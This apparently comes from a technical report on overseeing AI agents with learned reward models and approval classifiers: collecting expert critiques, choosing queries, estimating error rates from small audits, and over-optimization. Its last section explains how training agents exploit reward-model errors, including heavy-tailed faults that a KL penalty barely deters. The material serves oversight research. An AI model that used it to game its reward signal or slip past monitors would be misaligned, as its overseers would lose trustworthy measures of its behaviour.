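Updating the instructions meant having a strong model turn expert critiques into a rubric, or adding graded examples to the prompt. This was a large improvement on the original reward model for stories, with nearly all of the gain in the first round, but no improvement for plans. Haiku was already a fairly good judge of plans, perhaps partly because it and its stand-in expert come from the same developer. A human expert might disagree with it more.

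Fine-tuning, which changed the reward model's parameters, worked much better but needed more human answers at the start. Training on a small number of critiques made the story grader agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only with more data and repeated passes over it. The cheapest version for stories started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The ratios in the paper imply that it used roughly 7,500 grades instead of 150,000. At the earlier illustrative price of $50 per informed answer, that would cut the bill from $7.5 million to $375,000.

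The rubric method used most of its grades for checking. A strong model wrote each rubric from only 10 graded outputs. Choosing among 20 candidate rubrics for stories took 800 grades, some of them left over from earlier steps, and each check for over-optimization, done every 50 training steps, took another 100. A developer who plans only for the answers that go into the reward model would run out of grades early. The fine-tuned reward models were less prone to over-optimization, so the researchers could update them at fixed intervals without testing for it each time.

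The expert's written critiques were more useful than its scores. A reward model trained only to predict the scores failed within 200 training steps after every update, although it had as many graded stories as the most successful version. A model trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. The score-only model also produced a number directly, while the others wrote an analysis before grading, so the comparison slightly overstates the value of the critiques. Even so, human experts who find it hard to score quality could apparently give only critiques.

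Another test by Ye and Benton bears on when to collect the answers. They used the reward models from successive rounds to train new agents, each from the beginning. The models from the second and third rounds closed the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained agent's outputs, did not. All of the models agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the untrained agent's. The later models were more accurate only on what the agent produced after several hundred training steps. The later models had also learned from more critiques, which may explain part of the difference.

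These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The stand-in expert could write thousands of long critiques in the middle of a training run. Human experts would take weeks to write that many, and the agent would have to wait for them or keep training without them.

### Which outputs to ask about

Randomly chosen queries can waste human answers. In one of the Google DeepMind examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. If the overseer chooses between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", the reward model learns almost nothing about the comment, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which reading the overseer accepts.

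Asghari and colleagues find the more useful pair by attaching 100 small networks to one shared model. The networks start from different random values and learn from the same choices, so their predictions should differ only where the data don't determine the overseer's preference. The researchers then ask the overseer about the pair of outputs on which the predictions vary most. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that the overseer will prefer the first output, the variance is zero, because they all predict indifference. If half of them predict 90% and half 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and the overseer's answer will show which half was closer.

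Other attempts have gone less well. Christiano and colleagues chose queries by the disagreement among three networks, which did worse than choosing at random in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that the same approach didn't improve on random choice and slowed their updates, so they dropped it.

Ye and Benton tested three ways to choose the 5 to 10 graded examples that went into a prompt or rubric. From a pool of about 100 outputs, they chose at random, chose those the reward model graded least consistently, or chose those on which it disagreed most with the expert. None of these methods made the reward model agree better with the expert. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more from each other than the selection methods did.

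Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Google DeepMind selected thousands of queries, each of which changed the reward model's parameters, whereas Ye and Benton chose a handful of examples for a prompt. Selection also has less to gain with long critiques, which are informative whichever story they concern, than with pairs of outputs, which may be nearly identical when picked at random. Ye and Benton also measured uncertainty differently, by how much one model's grades for the same story varied between attempts. Much of that variation may be noise, which further answers won't remove. Finally, they needed about 1,000 grades to measure agreement cleanly, so their test could have missed a modest benefit.

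Selection should help most where informative cases are rare, as they are for approval predictors. In OpenAI's snapshot of coding agents, the reviewing model denied about one action in 1,430. At that rate, 1,000 random queries would have about an even chance of containing no denials. None of these studies tested such a setting. People may also find the selected cases hard to answer, while a simulated overseer doesn't.

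The number of queries worth making also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions, and the overseer prefers one of them with probability 1/2 + Δ. A majority vote over about 0.7/Δ² independent answers will identify the better action 95% of the time. In decision theory, regret is the total shortfall compared with making the best choice every time. Always taking the worse action adds 2Δ to the regret per decision, measured as the difference in how often the overseer prefers each action.

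| Overseer prefers the better action | Answers needed | Largest regret over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | About 17 | 400 |
| 52% of the time | About 1,700 | 40 |

Settling the close question takes 100 times as many answers and avoids only a tenth as much regret. A developer who wants low regret from few queries should therefore stop asking about near ties early. The number of answers needed to settle a gap of a given size doesn't grow with the number of decisions, so the share of decisions that need a query can keep falling as long as the agent and the overseer stay the same.

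This reasoning assumes that a stronger preference means the choice matters more, which isn't always true. In the earlier example of the well-hidden bug, reviewers chose the bug-free program only 55% of the time, so a rule that leaves near ties unresolved would not remove the bug.

Asking only where the reward model is uncertain also misses cases where the model is confident and wrong. In the example of the impatient overseer, all 100 networks might rate 800 words above 400, so developers using this method would never ask the overseer. They therefore also need audits to get a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong, which a sample of hard cases can't give without correction.

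### Correcting old answers without buying new ones

If fresh answers cost too much, a developer can try to get more out of the stored ones. The method that Ackermann and colleagues propose retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, but gives more weight to those that resemble the agent's current outputs. For a stored comparison of outputs a and b, the weight is

w = π(a)·π(b) / (π₀(a)·π₀(b))

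where π is the probability that the current agent produces an output and π₀ the probability that the starting agent did. If both outputs are now three times as likely as before, the comparison counts nine times as much. If both are a third as likely, it counts a ninth as much. The probability that the overseer prefers a to b doesn't appear because it would be the same above and below the line. The method therefore corrects for case shift but assumes that there has been no concept drift.

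In theory, reweighting enough stored answers gives the same reward model as fresh answers would, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the agent changes. The bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes four times as many comparisons. Weights on long outputs become so large that a few comparisons would outweigh all the others. For example, if an output has 100 words and each is on average 5% more likely than before, the whole output is about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such outputs gets a weight of about 17,000.

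To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This turns a weight of 17,000 into about 1.01, so the comparisons count almost equally again. They also change the training penalty so that, after each retraining, it measures the agent's distance from its most recent version instead of its starting one.

In tests on summarizing posts, the whole procedure raised the agent's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. When GPT-4.1 nano filled both roles, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

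The reweighting may not account for most of the gain. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full procedure reached 71.7%. Keeping the old reward model and moving only the penalty's reference point reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The weights were nearly equal, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the rest.

The method also requires the starting agent's probability for every stored output. A developer who collected the comparisons from a single known model has these probabilities, but they are usually unavailable for data from many public sources, such as the pairs the Skywork project gathered. Reweighting can also only change the emphasis among outputs that people have already judged. If the starting agent never wrote more than 200 words, reweighting its outputs cannot show that the overseer dislikes 800-word answers.

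## Measuring agreement from a small number of human labels

Developers usually have only a few audits from which to estimate how often a learned overseer is wrong. How much they can learn from these audits depends on how they chose the cases, which measure they calculate, and how consistently people answer the same query.

### Agreement when overseers approve nearly everything

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the model and the overseer give the same answer. Suppose an overseer would approve 9,900 of 10,000 actions and refuse the other 100. A program that approves everything agrees with this overseer 99% of the time but blocks none of the 100 bad actions. A model that blocks 80 of them, along with 150 actions the overseer would approve, is far more useful, but its raw agreement is lower, at 98.3%.

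| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that approves everything | 99% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Model | 98.3% | 0.48 | 20% | 1.5% |

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, as in the comparison of Anthropic's testers with its classifier. The model approves 97.7% of actions and the overseer 99%, so chance agreement is 0.977 × 0.99 + 0.023 × 0.01 = 0.9675. Raw agreement is 0.983, so kappa is (0.983 − 0.9675) / (1 − 0.9675) = 0.48.

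The program that approves everything gets a kappa of zero, but kappa also changes with the mix of cases. If the overseer refused half of all actions and the model kept the same two error rates, raw agreement would fall to 89% and kappa would rise to 0.79. A developer therefore needs to report both error rates and how common refusals are. When refusals are rare, even a model with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. In the example, 150 of the model's 230 blocks are wrong.

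### The ceiling set by human disagreement

No model can agree perfectly with people who disagree with one another. Suppose each person gives the group's usual answer to a yes-or-no query 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two people will then agree on 82% of queries. A model that always gives the usual answer will agree with any one person 90% of the time, and no model can do better, because nothing in the query predicts the slips.

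The highest possible agreement rate rises if the developer compares the model with a majority vote. The majority of three such people gives the usual answer 97% of the time, so the same model would score 97%, while a fourth person would score only 88%. An agreement rate of 90% could be the best possible result or a mediocre one, depending on whether the developer compared the model with one person or a majority. This is also how an AI labeller could match human preferences about summaries slightly more often than people matched one another.

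Human agreement varies widely between datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for 20 datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles larger groups of raters and missing answers. Alpha ranged from 0.01 for a set of preferences about synthetic speech to 0.90 for a dataset on loneliness. It was 0.60 for ratings of summaries, and below 0.2 for most of the datasets in which people chose between generated outputs, the kind of choice reward models learn from.

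Developers can estimate the ceiling for their own task by having two or more people answer some of the audits independently. High agreement doesn't show that the answers are good, though, since inattentive people can all approve the same dangerous commands.

### How little a small sample shows

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for its approval classifier rests on about 9 misses in 52 cases. Even if those 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice as high. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range

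(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of cases, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 9/52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many cases.

The same classifier's false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 ordinary actions, so its interval is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. Developers can therefore measure a safeguard's false-positive rate much more precisely than the rate at which it misses actions it should flag.

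Random audits give a poor estimate of how often the model misses a refusal, because few of them contain one. If the overseer would refuse 1% of actions, 500 audits will contain about five refusals. A model that missed one of those five would have an observed false-negative rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 62%.

These intervals cover only random sampling error, not bias in how the cases were chosen. For example, Anthropic's 52 cases include no oversteps that went unnoticed.

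### Correcting the model's average with a few audits

Developers often want a single number for an agent, such as the share of its actions the overseer would disapprove of. The quick method is to run the learned overseer on every action and report its disapproval rate. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat model judgments as the truth in this way or correct them with rules of thumb.

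This method can give wrong results even when agreement is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a model with 97% agreement can overestimate or underestimate the rate by 3 percentage points if all its errors run in one direction. Two agents' rates might have to differ by more than 6 points to guarantee that the model ranks them correctly.

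A model acting as judge can even rank better models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Two better models also get those 90 right, and one gets 2 of the remaining 10 while the other gets 8. The judge marks these extra correct answers wrong, so it scores the weaker model at 98 and the stronger one at 92. In a less extreme case, Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the knowledge test MMLU, to grade the ten leading models on that test, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

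Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's average using a small random sample of human answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, which for simple averages is the same as the difference estimator long used in survey statistics. Let f(x) be the model's answer on case x and y the overseer's, with 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval. The model judges N cases, and the overseer also answers n audits. The estimated disapproval rate is

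θ̂ = (average of f(x) over the N cases) + (average of y − f(x) over the n audits)

The first average contains the model's bias, and the second subtracts an estimate of it. The variance is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Because N is very large, the first term is tiny, so the precision depends mainly on the number of audits and on how often the model and the overseer disagree.

Suppose the model judges 100,000 decisions and disapproves of 4%. The overseer audits 500 of them, chosen at random, with these results:

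| | Model approves | Model disapproves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves | 470 | 5 | 475 |
| Overseer disapproves | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The model and the human disagree on 15 of the 500 audits, or 3%. The average correction is (10 − 5)/500, or +1 percentage point, which brings the estimate to 5%. The variance of the differences is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.77 percentage points. The first term adds less than 0.01 points to this.

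The human answers alone would also give 5%, but with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or 0.97 points. Matching the smaller error without the model would take about 800 audits, roughly 1.6 times as many. Adding the 100,000 model judgments narrows the 95% interval from 3.1–6.9% to 3.5–6.5%, a useful but modest gain for that many judgments.

The method does not give a more precise estimate of how many bad actions the model misses. In this sample, the model had 97% raw agreement with the overseer but missed 10 of the 25 actions the overseer disapproved of, a false-negative rate of 40%, with an interval from about 23% to 59%.

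A poor model can make the estimate worse. One that disapproved of a random 5% of actions would have the right average, but correcting it would double the variance of the human answers alone. Later versions of the method, including *PPI++* (2023), avoid this by giving the model's contribution a weight,

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N)·Var(f))

which is zero for the random model. In the worked example it is about 0.73, and it raises the gain from 1.6 to 1.75 times as many labels.

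The basic method assumes that the audits are a random sample of the same decisions and that the model has not learned from them. If a developer retrains the model on 500 audits and then uses the same 500 to correct it, the model will seem to need little correction because it was trained on those answers. Audits can serve both purposes, but the developer needs new ones to measure the retrained model.

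Another approach corrects the average using the model's error rates, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds into its estimates. In the simplest version of this idea, the true disapproval rate is

(observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

For the 500 audits this is (0.04 − 0.0105) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.0105), or 5% again. If the developer had instead used a false-negative rate of 17% from another set of cases, the estimate would have been 3.6%. Error rates measured elsewhere can therefore bias the result, and a model's false-negative rate varies a great deal with the kind of case, as it did in the tests of Claude Code's auto mode.

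*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* models how an LLM judge's ratings differ from people's. It assumes that each answer has an underlying human score, and that measurable features predict how the judge's rating differs from that score. In tests with six judges and two benchmarks, correcting for these features brought the judges' ratings closer to people's.

### Auditing suspicious cases more often

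A developer who can audit 500 decisions may want to choose those where the model is most likely to be wrong. The audits can still give a valid estimate of overall agreement, as long as every decision has some chance of being selected and the developer corrects for the unequal chances.

Suppose the 100,000 decisions follow the same proportions as the 500 audits. The model disapproves of 4,000, and the overseer would confirm 3,000 of those. The overseer would also disapprove of 2,000 of the 96,000 that the model approves. Suppose also that 1,500 of these misses are among 6,000 approvals that the model rated borderline. The developer could then audit 1 in 50 of the 10,000 decisions that the model disapproved of or rated borderline, and 1 in 300 of the rest.

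| | Decisions | Overseer would disapprove | Audits | Expected disapprovals found | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or borderline | 10,000 | 4,500 | 200 | 90 | 50 |
| All others | 90,000 | 500 | 300 | 1.7 | 300 |

The overseer would disapprove of about 92 audited actions, or 18%. That figure says nothing about the overall rate until the developer weights each answer by the inverse of its sampling probability. A disapproval from the first group stands for 50 and one from the second for 300, so the expected total is 90 × 50 + 1.7 × 300, or about 5,000. In general, if πᵢ is the probability of auditing case i, the estimate is

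θ̂ = (1/N)·Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the audited cases

Developers can combine this with the model's predictions by using (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/πᵢ as the correction.

The standard error in this example is about 0.52 points. Matching that with random sampling would take about 3.5 times as many labels. The audits would also find about 32 of the model's misses, compared with 10 in a random sample. The gain depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors, and in this example three quarters of the errors were in cases where the model was uncertain.

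Even so, most of the audits in this plan go to decisions that look safe. That group is so large that a small error in its estimated disapproval rate changes the total considerably. There is also about a 19% chance that its 300 audits contain no disapprovals, in which case the estimate would leave out those 500 bad actions.

Checking only the flagged decisions is a much worse mistake. The overseer would disapprove of 5% of all decisions, and the model is too lenient. But the overseer would confirm only 75% of the model's 4,000 disapprovals, which suggests that the true rate is 3% and that the model is too strict. No weighting can correct this, because the approved decisions had no chance of being selected. Retraining the model on these audits would make it approve more, since the only errors in the data would be false alarms.

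### Why judges save so few labels

The worked examples raise the question of how far a better correction could go. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit for random audits. With any number of free model judgments, no unbiased estimate can be worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and the overseer's. In the 500-audit example ρ² is 0.43, so the weighted method's gain of 1.75 is already the maximum. Running the model on another million decisions would not raise it.

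Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the agent they judge. Suppose the agent's output is good with probability b, and the judge agrees with the overseer at a rate between 0.5 and b. Then ρ² can't exceed one half, and using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. If the agent rarely errs, the best judge of this kind catches every mistake but also raises one false alarm per mistake, so someone still has to check which alarms are real.

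The condition is easy to meet when overseers approve nearly everything. A program that approves every action agrees with the overseer at exactly the rate b, so the limit applies to any model whose raw agreement is no higher than b. The model at the start of this section is one example, since its raw agreement is 98.3% and b is 99%. It is a useful safeguard because it blocks 80% of the bad actions, but using it to measure how often the agent misbehaves would help only about as much as having 1.4 times as many human labels.

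A judge that is more accurate than the agent can save more. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the agent, where ε is at most 1, the ceiling rises to 2/ε. In the 500-audit example, the judge errs on 3% of decisions and the agent on 5%, so ε is 0.6 and the ceiling is 3.3. The actual gain was about half that.

Dorner and colleagues looked for larger savings in practice on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. With yes-or-no judgments, the possible savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below 2 for models about as good as the judge. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on them, so a stronger judge still helps little if the agents it judges have improved as much.

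The limit applies when judging a task is about as hard as doing it, so it need not hold where checking is much easier or where there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. It also assumes that the developer picks audits uniformly at random. The larger gain in the previous example came from unequal sampling, which only requires a model to flag suspicious cases. But in Dorner and colleagues' tests of leading models, adding the judge's predictions when the developer already sampled by group rarely gained more than a further factor of two.

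### Certifying agreement by letting the model abstain

Acting only on confident predictions made Wu and colleagues' permission model more accurate, but did not guarantee any level of agreement with humans. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides such a guarantee. Its model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, and leaves the case to a stronger model or a person.

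The developer chooses the threshold using a few hundred human answers, 500 in the main experiments. Starting from a very strict threshold, the method counts how often the model disagrees with people on the cases it would answer. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate and relaxes the threshold as long as this limit stays below the target. For example, 3 disagreements in 50 cases and 12 in 200 are both 6%, but at 90% confidence the upper limits are about 13% and just under 9%, so only the second result certifies 90% agreement.

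In a test on summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement and accepted a 10% chance of missing it. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and answered 55.7% of the cases. When they picked GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate, without the upper limit, GPT-4 answered a similar share of cases (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. For conversations with chat assistants, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of cases when it answered all of them. The method reached a target of 85% agreement by answering 63.2% of them.

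Coverage depends on how well the model's confidence predicts human agreement. GPT-4's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer were both far too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and used the average probability as its confidence. This roughly halved the error in GPT-4's confidence.

The model mostly abstained on cases where people disagreed with each other. An average of 90.2% of people chose the majority's answer on the cases it answered, compared with 81.5% on the cases where it abstained. A person who takes over these harder cases will therefore often give an answer that others would dispute.

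The guarantee covers average agreement on the answered cases, so it has the same base-rate problem. If overseers approve 97% of actions, a program that approves everything could be certified at 95% agreement without ever abstaining. For an approval predictor, the developer would need to certify the false-negative rate instead, meaning the share of actions overseers would refuse that the predictor approves. This requires a calibration set with enough refusals.

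The proof also assumes that the calibration cases resemble the later ones. In a test where different chat assistants had produced the two sets, the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but an agent's outputs can change far more than that during training. The method relies on disagreement falling as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this may not hold in practice, and trains a separate model to estimate confidence. Abstaining can also distort comparisons between agents. If the model tends to abstain on an agent's worst outputs, as Dorner and colleagues warn, an average over the answered cases will overstate that agent's quality.

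### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Developers may also want to decide whether a model can replace the people who label their data. No single threshold for agreement works for every task, because people disagree with each other more on some tasks than on others. So recent tests compare the model with a human annotator on the same task.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model can replace human annotators, using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether the model's answers match the remaining annotators' answers at least as well as that annotator's do. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it beats at least half of the annotators by a statistically reliable margin. On nine of ten datasets,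 at least one of the six models tested passed with some prompt.

That test requires the same people to label every example, which is rare in large projects. The newer test by Omar and colleagues removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and three human answers for each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 among people may fall to 0.56, and an alpha of 0.90 only to 0.89.

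Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on the 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that has the model reason first, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each pairing raised this to 95 (47%), although picking the best of several attempts favours the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Models that passed with 300 cases would typically have passed with only about 100.

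Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others, including the loneliness dataset, where people agreed most closely. Replacing one person there with the best model cut alpha from 0.90 to 0.61, so models can fail even on tasks that people find clear.

One dataset had independently known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

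Passing the test means little if people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha among the human labelers was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by matching the majority when two groups of people hold different standards. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when the minority's view matters.

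Both tests measure whether a model is as good as another annotator from the same pool. If those annotators miss a certain kind of dangerous command, a model that also misses it can pass. If overseers approve 99% of actions, a random sample of 100 contains about one refusal, so the result would depend almost entirely on routine approvals. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for such unbalanced data. A developer replacing the people who approve an agent's actions would need that test and a sample containing extra actions those people would refuse.

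## How agents exploit the gap between the model and the overseer

A random audit estimates how often a reward model misjudges the outputs an agent currently produces. Training then favours outputs that the reward model overrates, as well as good ones, so the reward model can be accurate on a random sample and still be badly wrong about the outputs it scores highest.

### How much of a high score is error

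Suppose the true quality of an agent's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. A developer samples 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the selected output scores 4.6, but its true quality is 2.3 and the other 2.3 is error. If the developer could have selected by true quality, the average true quality would have been 3.2.

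On a random sample, this reward model would look unbiased, because its errors average zero. They average 2.3 only among the winners. The even split comes from a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for normally distributed quality and error, both with mean zero:

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

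If error and quality have equal variances, error makes up, on average, half of any high score, however many outputs the developer compares. If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, it makes up a fifth. On average, the true quality of the chosen output is always lower than its score, but it still rises with the score, so comparing more outputs never makes the result worse.

Harder selection can destroy the gain if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the error still has a variance of 1 but follows a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

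| Outputs to choose from | True quality of the winner, normal error | True quality of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With a million outputs and heavy-tailed error, the top-scoring output scores about 81 on average. A score that high requires either an extremely good output or an equally extreme error, and the error is far more likely, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

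*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the average quality of outputs above it falls back to that of unselected outputs. If both tails are light and quality has no upper limit, optimization can raise quality without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

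Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a language model, the larger one's scores looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that its errors are too. The assumption that errors are independent of quality probably fails. If a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on length, and quality may also depend on length.

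### The measured curves

In real training, the true score often rises for a while and then falls, which is worse than what happens in the example with normal error. Gao and colleagues measured this systematically in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human overseer. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized an agent against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

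They measured how far the agent had moved by its KL divergence from the starting agent. This is the average value of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), the quantity in the usual training penalty, over the outputs that the agent now produces. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score was

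R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In both formulas, α measures how much true improvement the agent gets for moving away from its start, and β measures how quickly that improvement erodes. Each method has its own α and β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, and beyond that the chosen output is worse than an unselected one. In reinforcement learning the decline is gentler, because log d grows more slowly than d.

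Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the case shift that training causes, where outputs are unlike any in the reward model's training data. Random error instead accounts for the gap between α and the faster rate at which the reward model's own score rises. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

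Larger reward models had a smaller β, so agents could optimize further against them before the true score fell. The number of comparisons had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. A 6-billion-parameter agent gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

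Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as Direct Preference Optimization. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

A more recent study supplies the missing rule for labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the best attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

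√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. In their mathematical model, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M outputs, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2·ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Moving the agent further than the labels can support adds risk without adding gain. Ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-n selection means choosing from ten times as many outputs.

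To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward models, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost equally well, so it is less certain that growth follows the square root than that it is slow. The proof also assumes that a label on one output gives no information about the quality of any other, but learned overseers are useful because they generalize. It covers only comparisons chosen in advance, and fresh answers might support larger gains.

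### Over-optimization after repeated relabelling

The formula for reinforcement learning suggests how much fresh answers should help. Suppose the developer divides a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Relabelling with k stages therefore adds β·d·log k. Each extra stage adds less than the one before, so going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down if the stages became too short.

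Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated relabelling over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the latest agent's answers for each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new agent. After one round, strong optimization drove the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive with every way they tried of combining the data, as long as each new agent started from the original one. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained.

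Their best procedure trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the agent from its original version every round. The worst procedure continued training the latest agent, which over-optimized early. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the newer reward models were better. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes this kind of continuation, so its results are too favourable when an early stage goes wrong. A developer may have to discard the agent as well as the reward model to benefit from fresh answers.

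The experiments used small models, with 410 million parameters in the agent and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. Larger reward models improved the alternatives, including methods that average the old and new agents' parameters. Restarting also discards whatever the agent had learned correctly.

### Penalties for leaving the starting point

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, agents trained with the penalty had the same gold score as those trained without it. The penalty kept agents from moving too far from that policy but did not raise their peak gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

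Stopping early avoids the decline just as well if the developer knows when to stop. The developer can't tell this from the reward model's score, which keeps rising. Ye and Benton stopped when fresh expert ratings began to fall, but this method requires more expert ratings at every check. The rule from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough limit in advance, but to use it a developer would have to estimate how far labels generalize between prompts.

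Neither method is reliable against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose ordinary outputs score between −3 and 3, but one in a million triggers a fault in the reward model and scores 1,000. If the agent produces that output 1% of the time, its average score rises by 10, while its KL divergence is only about 0.08. Choosing the better of two ordinary outputs produces more than twice as much divergence and raises the average score by less than 1. A penalty on KL divergence therefore barely discourages the agent from exploiting the fault.

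Kwa and colleagues used an automated search for high-scoring text to look for such faults in the 7-billion-parameter model. They found none that would let an agent gain much reward with only a small KL divergence. An agent that used their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They conclude that a KL penalty alone can't explain why current training works, and that the penalty would fail against a future reward model with heavy-tailed errors. Capping the scores prevents this failure, because no single output can then raise the average by much.

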